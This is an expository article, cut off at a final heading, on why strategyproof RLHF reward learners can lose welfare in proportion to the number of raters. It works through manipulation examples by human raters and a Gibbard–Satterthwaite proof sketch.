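# Why strategyproof reward learners lose welfare in proportion to the number of rater types

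## The problem: learning one reward from raters who disagree and may misreport

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores every possible response, and then adjust the system to produce high-scoring responses. The result is a policy, a rule that specifies the system's action, or the probability of each possible action, in each situation.

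When one rater wants a medical answer hedged and another wants it blunt, a single policy has to serve both, so somebody must decide how to combine their reports. Under most ways of combining them, a rater can sometimes shift the result in their favor by misreporting. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that annotators may label strategically if they believe it will bring them better outcomes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) goes further and treats annotators as strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule. On that view, collecting labels is a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who act in their own interest.

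One remedy is to build the learner so that raters never gain by misreporting. Economists call such a rule strategyproof, or truthful. But Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the worst case, a strategyproof learner achieves at most 1/k of the best policy's welfare, where k is the number of raters.

### From comparisons to rewards

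The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(a) for the reward that a rater gets from response a. The rater then prefers a to b with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

If the two options have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to pick either. If a is ahead by 1, the rater picks it about 73% of the time, and if a is ahead by 3, about 95%. The labels are less noisy when the rater cares more, so even plain "left" or "right" answers carry information about the strength of a preference. To fit the reward model, the developers search for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. Only the difference between the two rewards affects a label's probability, so adding ten to both would not change it.

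Most theoretical work on RLHF also assumes that rewards are linear. Each response has known numerical features, and each rater has a reward parameter θ, a list with one weight per feature. The rater's reward for a response is the inner product of θ and the response's features, which is the sum of each feature times its weight. If the features are accuracy, brevity and warmth, a rater with θ = (2, 1, 0) gives a response with features (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) a reward of 1.8 + 0.2 + 0 = 2. Knowing θ is therefore enough to compute this rater's reward for any response, including those the rater has never seen.

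Assuming a linear reward is less restrictive than it sounds. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that the reward has to be linear only in the chosen features, not in the raw attributes of an outcome, so a developer can handle a nonlinear preference by adding features. They also note that results for the linear model hold only approximately if training changes the features as well as the weights, or if the features leave out something people care about.

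### One policy for many raters

Each of the k raters has a true parameter θ, and rater i's utility from a policy is the policy's expected reward under that rater's parameter. Kleine Buening and colleagues define social welfare as the average of these utilities over the k raters. Because rewards are linear in the parameter, the raters' average reward for a response equals the reward under their average parameter. A learner that knew every true θ could therefore average them and look for the best policy under that average.

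Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters are representative of the population whose preferences the system should follow. Without that assumption, the theorem applies only to the raters' welfare. If a company hires a few dozen contractors to label data for millions of users, the theorem covers the users' welfare only if the contractors and users happen to have similar tastes.

Two numbers measure how far a learned policy falls short. Suboptimality is the best achievable welfare minus the welfare achieved. The welfare ratio is the welfare achieved divided by the best achievable, so it is at most 1. Much of the literature reports the inverse, a loss factor of at least 1, so a welfare ratio of 1/k is equivalent to a loss factor of k. For example, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines the distortion of a training method as the worst-case ratio of the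 optimal average utility to the average utility of the learned policy.

### What it means to report truthfully

Even an honest rater's labels are partly random, so Kleine Buening and colleagues define truthfulness by the rater's choice of parameter rather than by single labels. Each rater receives a fixed set of comparisons and chooses a parameter, and the Bradley–Terry model with that parameter then generates the labels. A rater who doesn't choose their true parameter labels as a person with different tastes would.

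Let $\mathcal{D}_i^*$ be the labels that rater i produces honestly, $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_i$ the labels that come from some other parameter, $\mathcal{D}_{-i}$ the labels of everybody else, $\hat\pi$ the policy that the learner computes from all of them, and $J_i$ rater i's true utility. The learner is strategyproof if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\mathcal{D}_i^*, \mathcal{D}_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_i, \mathcal{D}_{-i}))\big]$$

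for every rater i, every false parameter and every possible set of labels from the others. The expectation runs over the noise in rater i's own labels.

Strategyproofness is demanding because honesty has to be at least as good for a rater as any lie, whatever the other raters do, even if they lie too. Game theorists call honesty a weakly dominant strategy in that case, and it means a rater never needs to guess how the others will behave. Raters in this model care about the final policy, so a lie that distorts the fitted reward without changing the policy gains them nothing.

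The standard is lenient in another respect. A rater who labels honestly may see afterwards that the noise went against them and that flipping one answer would have helped. Kleine Buening and colleagues deliberately leave out such flipping because it would blur the line between manipulation and correcting noise. If anything, this makes their impossibility result stronger, because the bound covers every learner that is safe against false parameters, including those that are also safe against selective flipping.

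Wojtowicz and colleagues have each person report a parameter directly instead of providing labels. Their inequality is otherwise the same. It requires a truthful report to do at least as well in expectation as any other report, at every combination of reports. The difference matters little for how much welfare is lost by requiring truthfulness, because the loss remains when the learner has unlimited data and knows each reported parameter exactly.

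### The bound and a population of four

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected suboptimality of any strategyproof learner is at least (k−1)/k. As a corollary, the welfare ratio is at most 1/k.

Suppose a news service wants one house style for its automatic summaries, and four raters compare five candidates. Each rater has a different favourite among styles A, B, C and D, and finds the other three nearly worthless. All four raters like style S, a plain summary, almost as much as their favourite.

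| | A | B | C | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Rater 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.96 |

The zeros stand for very small rewards, which are slightly different in the exact construction so that every rater has a strict ranking. The table fits the linear model if each style has its own feature, equal to 1 for that style and 0 for the rest. Each rater's row is then that rater's θ.

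Picking any one rater's favourite yields a total of about 1, while picking S yields 3.96. The theorem uses averages, which are 0.25 and 0.99 here, so the suboptimality is 0.74 and the welfare ratio is about 0.253. As the value of S approaches 1, the suboptimality approaches 3/4 and the ratio approaches 1/4, which are (k−1)/k and 1/k for k = 4. With a hundred raters, each with a private favourite, the same table gives a ratio close to 1/100.

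S is the sensible choice, and a learner that averaged the four raters' true parameters would pick it. But rater 1 can gain by misreporting. If rater 1 labels as though A were worth 4 and the other three are honest, A's average rises to 1.00, against 0.99 for S, and the learner picks A. Rater 1 gains 0.01 and the other three lose 0.99 each. A truthful rule has to remove every opportunity of this kind, and as a result some population of raters can make it choose one person's favourite, for a total of about 1. The proof that no truthful rule can avoid this uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting.

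More data would not help, because the theorem already allows the learner any number of samples. The bound therefore does not come from the statistical difficulty of detecting weak preferences, although Rater 1's preference is hard to detect. They prefer A to S by only 0.01, so under the Bradley–Terry formula they pick A in about 50.25% of comparisons, and it would take something like 160,000 comparisons to tell this reliably from a coin toss.

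The welfare ratio depends on where zero lies. Adding 10 to every number in the table leaves the raters' comparisons and the suboptimality of 0.74 unchanged, but it raises the welfare ratio from 0.253 to 10.25/10.99, or about 0.93. "A quarter of the best achievable welfare" therefore has a meaning only once zero welfare has been defined. In the construction that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, each rater's favourite is worth 1 and their least preferred option 0, which is a reasonable convention for people whose rewards have no natural common scale. Anyone who applies the figure 1/k to another setting has to apply the same convention there. The suboptimality doesn't depend on the zero, but it grows tenfold if all rewards do.

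### What "worst case" means

The bound limits the welfare that a strategyproof learner can guarantee. For any such learner, there is some population of raters, real or hypothetical, on which it achieves no more than about 1/k of the best welfare. The bound doesn't show how well the learner will do on the raters a given developer has hired. The abstract that Kleine Buening and colleagues published at NeurIPS includes the words "in the worst case". An earlier version left them out, and its readers could easily have concluded that truthful learners always perform k times worse.

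Not every set of raters produces a loss near the bound. If all raters agree, a rule that always picks rater 1's favourite is truthful and loses nothing. The loss in the four-rater table also depends heavily on the last column, the value of S. If S is worth 0.5 to everyone, the best total is 2 and one rater's favourite yields 1, so the ratio is a half. If S is worth 0.25, the loss disappears. To come near the bound, each rater's favourite must be worthless to everyone else, and there must be a compromise that each rater values almost as much as their own favourite. Real disagreements may sometimes look like this, but probably not often.

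Wojtowicz and colleagues have some evidence on real preferences, from people's choices in four areas (kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and responses from language models). They fitted linear parameters to these choices and computed the welfare under a truthful rule that picks one participant at random and follows that person's wishes. The rule lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators, so if 1/k were a forecast, the rule would have achieved less than 0.05% of the best welfare there. Unlike the measure above, theirs sets zero at the welfare of a system that chooses at random between two options, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain. They also prove that the rule's worst case is unboundedly bad in their setting. That proof relies on a few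 people with very intense preferences facing a large majority with weak opposite ones, and the four datasets do not have that structure.

A worst-case bound still matters to a developer who wants to make a guarantee before knowing who the raters will be. For anyone else, whether the bound applies to a given learner depends on some fairly concrete questions.

- Are the raters' own preferences what the learner should serve? Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that in some cases annotators seem to have the job of extending the designers' preferences to new cases. Average rater welfare is then the wrong yardstick, and a loss of it may not matter.
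- Can a rater in fact gain by misreporting, and how much damage does it do? If the answer is "hardly any", truthfulness may not be worth buying.
- Is the learner exactly strategyproof, or does it only keep the gain from lying small? The bound is a theorem about the exact property.
- Does the learner settle on one definite policy, or does it leave part of the choice to chance?
- How many of the k raters really differ? A thousand raters may fall into three rater types, groups whose members share the same reward function, and it is not obvious that the loss should then be a thousandfold.
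- Can the raters hold every possible ranking of the available policies? In the table they could, since each style had a feature to itself. Where the features or the policies have more structure, some rankings never occur, and truthful rules that do better may exist.
- Can the developer pay the raters? The bound concerns learners that work without money, and several other proposals for truthful feedback rely on payments.

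## Testing whether a reward learner can be manipulated

We can test whether a reward learner is manipulable by holding the other raters' reports fixed and computing the learned policy twice, once from one rater's true parameter and once from a false one. If the false report produces a policy with higher reward under their true parameter, the learner is manipulable and therefore not strategyproof. One such case is enough to show this, but showing that a learner is strategyproof requires a proof that no such case exists.

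When a developer can't prove that a reward learner is strategyproof, they can have a computer search for the most profitable lie, but a weak search will make a manipulable learner look safe. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes this problem in auctions run by neural networks. Designers trained the networks with a penalty on what a bidder could gain by misreporting. The search often missed the best misreport, and some auctions that looked truthful in training failed against stronger attacks.

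The examples below are small enough to check by hand. They assume unlimited labels on varied comparisons, so the learner recovers each reported parameter exactly and any gain comes from lying rather than sampling noise.

### A learner that maximises average reward

In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed a learner for raters who disagree. It records who supplied each label, estimates a separate reward parameter for each rater, and looks for the single policy with the highest collective welfare. Estimates from limited data are uncertain, so the learner scores each policy under the least favourable parameters that still fit the labels. With unlimited labels only one set of parameters fits, and the version that targets average welfare maximises the average reported reward. Zhong and colleagues assume honest feedback, and they acknowledge in the current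 version of the paper that the method need not be strategyproof.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that it isn't, using two raters and two actions.

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (1/2, 1/2) | (3/4, 0) |
| Rater 1's true reward, θ = (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2's true reward, θ = (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| True average | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Rater 1's false report, θ = (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
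| Average with the false report | 1/4 | 3/8 |

If both raters are honest, the learner picks *a* and rater 1 gets 1/2. Rater 1 doesn't care about the second feature but falsely reports disliking it. Option *a* then appears worthless to rater 1, so the learner switches to *b*, and rater 1 gets 3/4. Rater 2 drops from 1/2 to 0, and the true average falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

The lie would be hard to notice from individual labels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, rater 1 marks b as better than a in about 56% of comparisons when honest, and in about 68% when using the false parameter.

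The main version of the learner in Zhong and colleagues maximises Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the parties' rewards, after adding a constant C to every reward to keep it positive. The same lie also manipulates this version. With two raters, the option with the larger product of rewards wins. Honest reports give (C + 1/2)² for a and C(C + 3/4) for b, so a wins. The lie lowers a's product to C(C + 1/2), so b wins.

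Forcing every reported parameter to have length 1 (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) doesn't stop rater 1 from lying successfully. The rule excludes the false parameter (1, −1), which is longer than the true one, but rater 1 can report (0.6, −0.8) instead, which has length 1. The reported total is then −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4 for a and 0.45 for b, so b still wins.

### A learner that looks after the worst-off

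Some learners have a different aim. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sort the feedback into sub-populations, fit a reward function to each, and choose the policy that maximizes the worst-off group's reward. They worry that a single reward model follows the majority and ignores everyone else.

Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the two actions and rater 1, but change rater 2's parameter to (1/2, 1/2). They treat each rater as a group and leave out the penalty that keeps the trained policy close to the original model. Action a gives both raters a reward of 1/2, while action b gives rater 1 3/4 and rater 2 3/8. The minimum is 1/2 for a and 3/8 for b, so the learner picks a when both raters report honestly. If rater 1 again reports (1, −1), action a appears to give rater 1 a reward of 0. The minimum for a falls to 0, and the learner picks b. Rater 1's reward rises from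 1/2 to 3/4, as before.

This lie raises true average welfare from 1/2 under a to 9/16 under b. But it lowers the learner's own objective, since the worst-off rater now gets 3/8 instead of 1/2. So a learner can fail the test without any loss of average welfare, and how much harm manipulation does has to be calculated separately.

The example also gives one rater more influence than they would usually have. When several hundred people share a fitted reward, one person's labels barely change it, so the lie works only if the group is very small or many members tell it together.

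### How much damage one liar can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single lying rater can destroy nearly all the welfare when the learner maximises average reward. Their construction has k raters, parameters of length at most B and feature vectors of length at most L. With k = 11, B = 10 and L = 1, ten raters care only about the first feature, and each has the parameter (1, 0, 0). The remaining rater, rater 1, cares only about the second feature and has the parameter (0, 1, 0). Nobody cares about the third feature. Action a has features (0.990, 0, 0) and action b has features (0, 0.1, 0.995).

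| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Ten honest raters, total reward | 9.90 | 0 |
| Rater 1's true reward | 0 | 0.10 |
| True total | 9.90 | 0.10 |
| Rater 1's false report, θ = (0, 0, 10) | 0 | 9.95 |
| Reported total | 9.90 | 9.95 |

Rater 1 claims to care enormously about the third feature. Action b has a lot of that feature, so the learner picks b. Rater 1 gains 0.10, and the true total falls from 9.90 to 0.10. The 0.1 in b's feature vector stands for a number ε that can be arbitrarily small, so the remaining welfare can be arbitrarily close to zero.

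The attack works by exaggerating intensity. In the general construction, each honest rater's parameter has length B/(k−1), while the liar reports length B, equal to the honest raters' lengths combined. If the learner scaled every report to length 1, the liar would add only 0.995 to b and the attack would fail, although the lie (0.6, −0.8) from the first example would still work. Truthful rules have to go further and ignore intensity almost entirely, for reasons better explained alongside randomised learners.

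Exaggerating is also fairly easy. An honest rater 1 would mark b as better than a about 52% of the time. To report length 10, rater 1 only has to pick the response with more of the third feature practically every time. When a rater's labels are perfectly consistent, the best-fitting parameter grows until it reaches the developer's cap. An honest rater who is unusually consistent gets the same extra weight without meaning to.

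The published proposition gives the best achievable welfare as nearly BL and the welfare after the lie as ε, but these are totals over raters, and welfare is an average. The correct values are about BL/k and ε/k, or 0.90 and 0.009 in the table. The correction doesn't change their ratio, about 1% here, so the claim that one liar can destroy almost all the welfare holds in relative terms.

The claim is too strong as a statement about suboptimality. With reports capped at length B, one rater can shift the reported total by at most 2BL in favour of one policy over another. The learner always picks the policy with the highest reported total, so a lie lowers the group's true reward by at most 2BL, or 2BL/k per rater. For a fixed cap, the per-rater bound shrinks as raters join. With a hundred honest raters in the table instead of ten, a would total 99 and the liar's 9.95 would not change the learner's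 choice. The construction's ratio is so bad because the honest raters' preferences are weak compared with the cap.

### Pooled labels and the Borda count

The learners above estimate a separate reward for each rater or group. The standard method instead pools all the labels and fits one reward model, without recording who gave each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters disagree, the fitted rewards rank the options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

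The reason is short. Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins, and let $\hat r$ be the fitted reward. At the best fit, raising or lowering $\hat r(a)$ slightly can't improve the match to the labels, and for the Bradley–Terry model this condition is

$$\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b) \;=\; \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{e^{\hat r(a)}}{e^{\hat r(a)} + e^{\hat r(b)}}.$$

The left side is a's actual win rate, summed over its rivals, and the right side is the win rate that the fitted rewards predict. An option with a higher fitted reward has a higher predicted win rate, so it also has a higher actual one. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give every option its own score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large rewards so that a best fit always exists. This penalty doesn't change the order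 of the options.

Pooling the comparisons defeats the attack on the ten honest raters. If a and b are the only options, each honest rater picks a about 73% of the time and the liar never does, so a still wins 66% of the pooled comparisons. Even a rater who feels strongly can only vote the same way every time.

But the Borda count has its own well-known weakness, which is that participants may gain by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite the voting literature for this but don't work through an example. A simple one needs only three raters and four options. Raters 1 and 2 rank the options X, Y, Z, W, and rater 3 ranks them Y, X, Z, W. Suppose for simplicity that they label without noise, and count one win for an option each time a rater places it above another.

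| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins if all are honest | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Wins if rater 3 reports Y, Z, W, X | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

X wins if every rater labels honestly. Rater 3 wants Y to win but cannot raise Y's score, because rater 3 already marks Y as better than everything else. Rater 3 can instead lower X's score by marking X as worse than Z and W, which voting theorists call burying. X then has two fewer wins, so Y wins, even though two of the three raters prefer X to Y. The lie does not hurt rater 3, because Z and W were never going to win.

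The Borda count rewards this because X's score depends on comparisons with options that have no chance of winning. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that contributors can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide. A rater free to choose would submit many labels comparing X with Z and W.

Burying gets riskier when other raters do it too. If there are four raters, two with each of the same two rankings, and all of them move the rival favourite to the bottom, X and Y have six wins each. Z is chosen with eight, although every rater honestly ranks it third.

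### What real raters do

All of this shows what a rater could gain, but there seems to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 that measures whether real annotators misreport to steer a model. Recent work on annotator behaviour covers other problems, which are easy to mistake for manipulation in the data.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that annotators have no bad intentions but will answer randomly to save effort if nobody monitors them. Random answers do much less harm than lies. In the Bradley–Terry model, they correspond to a parameter of zero, so a learner that maximises average reward treats the rater as indifferent between all policies. In pooled data, they push every win rate towards one half without changing the order of the options.

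Unstable opinions are more troublesome. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had scored near-identical items more than once in two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, 136 of 683 pairs of repeated scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 did. One PRISM annotator gave the same exchange of greetings a 10, a 50 and a 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the items were identical and the scores differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as answers from people with no real opinion to report and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. Inattention doesn't seem to explain all the inconsistencies, since they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

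These errors don't cancel out, either. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Nothing in the study points to a campaign to loosen the model's limits, though a developer who found such a skew might suspect one.

Consistency checks would probably miss a strategic rater. The liars in the examples above each pick one false parameter and stick to it, so their answers to repeated questions would be at least as consistent as an honest person's. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. If the pool included a few liars, the same filter would keep them and remove honest people whose labels dilute the liars' influence.

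Whether raters have a reason to lie depends on who they are. A strategic rater has to care about the final policy, know roughly how the learner combines reports, and have some idea of what the other raters will say. A contractor who labels responses for strangers may meet none of these conditions. *How Humans Help LLMs* notes that the finished model's performance is a delayed and noisy signal of any one annotator's effort. For the same reason, an annotator would struggle to see whether a lie had worked. The most destructive example also has the weakest motive, since rater 1 gains 0.1 by reducing welfare by 9.8 units. A more plausible worry is an organised group that volunteers as raters because it wants the model to take its side, but none of these datasets can show how common such groups are.

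## Proving the bound for a learner that outputs one definite policy

One simple truthful learner reads rater 1's parameter, picks rater 1's favourite action and ignores everyone else's labels. Rater 1 has no reason to lie, and nobody else can affect the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove, in effect, that no truthful learner guarantees more welfare than this one. They turn an arbitrary truthful learner into a voting rule and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which every truthful voting rule with more than two possible winners is a dictatorship.

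Assume for now that the learner observes every reported θ exactly and answers with a single action, without using chance.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule takes a ranking of the candidates from each voter and returns a winner. The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that almost every such rule gives somebody a reason to lie. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved it independently. Suppose that

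- the rule is deterministic, so the same rankings always produce the same winner;
- each voter may submit any strict ranking of the candidates;
- at least three candidates can win, each under some set of rankings;
- no voter can ever get a winner they truly prefer by submitting a false ranking.

Then the rule is dictatorial. There is one fixed voter, and the winner is always that voter's favourite among the candidates who can win.

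*Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) gives the theorem for rules under which every candidate can win. The version above follows because, under a truthful rule, the winner can't depend on where voters rank a candidate who never wins. If it did, some voter could gain by misreporting that candidate's rank.

### Why three possible winners force a dictator

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem has many proofs. In *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, Ninjbat (2018) lists induction, contradiction, pivotal voters, other impossibility theorems and computer assistance as standard approaches to results of this kind. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) adds topology. For two voters and three candidates, a proof fits into a few paragraphs.

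The proof starts from a property called monotonicity. Suppose a truthful rule picks A, and one voter then changes their ranking without moving any candidate from below A to above A. The rule must still pick A, because switching to another candidate B would let some voter gain by lying. If the voter originally ranked B above A, they could gain by submitting the new ranking as a lie. If they originally ranked B below A, they still do, so a voter who truly held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.

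Monotonicity implies that a candidate whom both voters rank first must win. The candidate wins under some pair of rankings, and lifting them to the top of both ballots can't make them lose. Monotonicity also implies that if both voters prefer A to B, B can't win. If B did win, B would still win after both voters moved A to first place and B to second, but A must win then because both voters rank A first.

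Now let voter 1 rank the candidates A, B, C and voter 2 rank them B, A, C. C can't win, since both voters prefer A. Suppose the rule picks A (if it picks B, swap the voters' roles). If voter 2 submits B, C, A instead, C still can't win, because both voters prefer B to C. B can't win either, because a voter 2 whose true ranking is B, A, C would then gain by lying. So A still wins. Since voter 2 now ranks nothing below A, monotonicity implies that A keeps winning however voter 2 changes the ballot and however voter 1 reorders B and C. A therefore wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first, and we say that voter 1 controls A.

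The same argument works for any pair of candidates. For B and C, it shows that either voter 1 controls B or voter 2 controls C. But voter 2 can't control C, because voter 1 controls A, and both candidates would win if voter 1 put A first and voter 2 put C first. So voter 1 controls B and, by the same reasoning, C, which makes voter 1 a dictator.

Adding more voters still leaves a dictator. With three voters, let voters 1 and 2 always submit identical rankings. They then act as a single voter, so either voter 3 or the pair is a dictator. If it is voter 3, monotonicity extends this to ballots on which voters 1 and 2 disagree. If it is the pair, fix voter 3's ranking. By the two-voter argument, either voter 1 or voter 2 is then the dictator. It must be the same one for every ranking voter 3 could submit, because otherwise voter 3 could gain by lying whenever they preferred the other one's favourite.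 Repeating this step extends the result to any number of voters.

The argument fails with only two candidates because one step needs a third. Voters 1 and 2 can then both control A without contradiction. The resulting rule picks A unless both voters want B, and it is truthful without being a dictatorship. Majority voting between two candidates is truthful for a similar reason. A voter can lie only by supporting the candidate they like less, which can only help that candidate.

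### Turning a reward learner into a voting rule

Kleine Buening and colleagues start with an arbitrary truthful learner, which may average parameters, take medians or use some other method. They build a voting rule around it as follows.

1. Collect a ranking of m candidates from each of k voters.
2. Set up a reward-learning problem with one state (a single prompt, say) and m actions, one for each candidate.
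3. Give each action a feature of its own, as with the summary styles earlier, so that each entry of θ is the reward for one action. Researchers call these one-hot features.
4. Convert each voter's ranking into a rater's θ. The favourite action gets a reward of 1, the second gets 1 − δ, and the action in place j gets δ(m − j) for every j above 2, where δ is a small positive number.
5. Run the learner on these k parameters and declare the candidate that matches its chosen action the winner.

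With four actions and δ = 0.01, the rewards from first place to last are 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0. A voter who ranks the candidates C, A, D, B becomes a rater with θ = (0.99, 0, 1, 0.01). The rewards stay in the order of the ranking as long as δ is below 1/(m − 2).

This voting rule is truthful because the learner is. Suppose a voter could gain by submitting a false ranking. The voter would truly rank the new winner higher, so the matching action would have a higher reward under the matching rater's true θ. That rater could then get this action by reporting the θ for the false ranking, which is impossible if the learner is truthful. Truthfulness means that a rater can't gain by reporting any of infinitely many false parameters, but for four actions the proof uses only 23 of them, one for each false ranking.

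The bound also applies to a learner under which raters lie, as long as each rater's lie is their best strategy whatever the others do. The developer could build a second learner that takes honest reports, distorts them as the raters would have done, and produces the same policies. Honesty would be optimal under this second learner, so the bound would apply to it and hence to the original. This is the revelation principle, which the forum essay *strategyproof mechanisms impossibilities* cites as the reason for studying truthful rules.

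The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that, on these problems, the learner either always picks one fixed rater's favourite among the actions it ever picks, or picks at most two different actions across all possible reports.

### A dictatorial learner

Let rater 1 be the dictator in a group of five, with four actions and δ = 0.01. This learner does badly on a population in which the other four raters rank rater 1's favourite action last.

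| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Raters 2 to 5, each | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1 | 4.99 | 3.97 | 0.04 |

The learner picks A for a total of 1, although B would give 4.99. The averages are 0.2 and 0.998, so the suboptimality is 0.798 and the welfare ratio is about 0.2004. For general k, the totals are 1 and k − δ. As δ shrinks towards zero, the suboptimality approaches (k − 1)/k and the ratio approaches 1/k, which are 0.8 and 0.2 for k = 5. The bound is a limit that no single population of this form reaches.

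If the learner never picks A, the same table works with the names changed, because the dictator's favourite can be any action the learner sometimes picks.

Four of these five people agree completely, and even the dictator would lose only 0.01 by going along with them. The four-rater table with the compromise style S needed much more disagreement. A fixed dictator does badly whenever the dictator is the odd one out. If the developer had made rater 2 the dictator, this group would have lost nothing, but a different group would have done badly.

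### A learner that uses only two actions

If the learner instead only ever picks C or D, perhaps by majority vote, a population that unanimously prefers the other two actions gets almost nothing.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five raters | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

This learner's best option is C, which averages 0.01 when an average of 1 was available. The suboptimality is therefore at least 0.99 and the ratio at most 0.01, and these bounds approach 1 and 0 as δ shrinks. A learner that always picks the same action does no better.

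So confining the learner to two actions is worse than having a dictator, and the bound comes from the dictatorial case. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each rater's favourite is worth 1 to that rater, the dictator's favourite gives a total of at least 1, and no action can give more than k. A dictatorial learner that can pick every action therefore guarantees a ratio of 1/k, and no truthful deterministic learner guarantees more. In the worst case, a developer who insists on exact truthfulness and one definite answer can't do better than ignoring all raters but one.

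### Why these rewards

With the rewards in step 4, an action's total welfare approaches the number of raters who rank it first or second as δ approaches zero. The bound follows because a dictator's favourite may be in the top two for only one rater, while another action is in the top two for all k raters.

All raters in the construction also assign the same reward to a given place in their rankings. Chakrabarty and Swamy (2013), in *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences*, call such preferences homogeneous and note that maximising total reward then amounts to using a scoring rule (a voting rule, such as the Borda count, that gives points for each place). The loss of a factor of k therefore appears even when all raters use the same scale, so the bound doesn't depend on some raters caring far more than others.

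### How many actions the proof needs

Kleine Buening and colleagues phrase the two-action case slightly differently. They consider all the populations in which the raters agree. To avoid a disastrous loss, the learner must always pick the group's first or second choice. Any pair of actions can be the top two, so every pair must contain an action that the learner sometimes picks. The learner can therefore leave out at most one action. With four actions, it uses at least three, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem requires.

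The March 2025 version of the proof requires k ≥ 4 at this step. But k is the number of raters, and the argument counts actions, so the condition should presumably be m ≥ 4. Readers with two or three raters might conclude from the printed condition that the theorem doesn't apply to them, but it does. With two raters and four actions, the dictator's total is 1 against 2 − δ, and the ratio approaches a half as δ approaches 0.

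With exactly three actions, the step fails as written. Suppose the learner uses only A and B, and every rater ranks C first and A second. Under the rewards in step 4, A is worth 1 − δ to each rater, so picking A loses almost no welfare.

The bound also holds for three actions, because a truthful deterministic learner can respond only to the raters' rankings when those rankings have no ties. Suppose two parameters rank the actions identically, but the learner picks a different action depending on which one a rater reports. A rater whose true parameter leads to the lower-ranked action would lie to get the higher-ranked one. So a learner that never picks C under the original rewards never picks C under any other rewards that produce strict rankings. Now let C be worth 1 to everyone, A 0.01 and B nothing. The learner then gets at most 1% of the best welfare.

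The proof cannot be repaired for two actions. If each rater's preferred action is worth 1 and the other 0, an action's total value is the number of raters who prefer it. Majority vote always picks the action with the higher total, so a truthful learner that uses it loses no welfare.

### Whether raters can hold every ranking

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem requires that voters could hold any ranking of the responses, which one-hot features allow but other features may not. Suppose the only feature is length, and three responses have 100, 200 and 300 words. A linear reward then rises with length, falls with it or stays constant, so the only possible strict rankings are shortest-first and longest-first. No voter can rank the 200-word response first, so the theorem doesn't apply.

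Under linear rewards, m actions allow all m! rankings only if there are at least m − 1 features and the actions' feature vectors are affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. Four responses therefore need at least three features. A reward model with thousands of features can easily meet these conditions, so the mathematics alone doesn't rule out the bad populations, though real people may not hold all those rankings.

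The theorem is also about learners meant to work for any set of features. A developer whose learner handles one fixed set of features and policies has to check whether that set is rich enough for the proof to apply. The theorem does not apply to some policy sets, which allow truthful rules based on medians.

### What happens when reward scales differ

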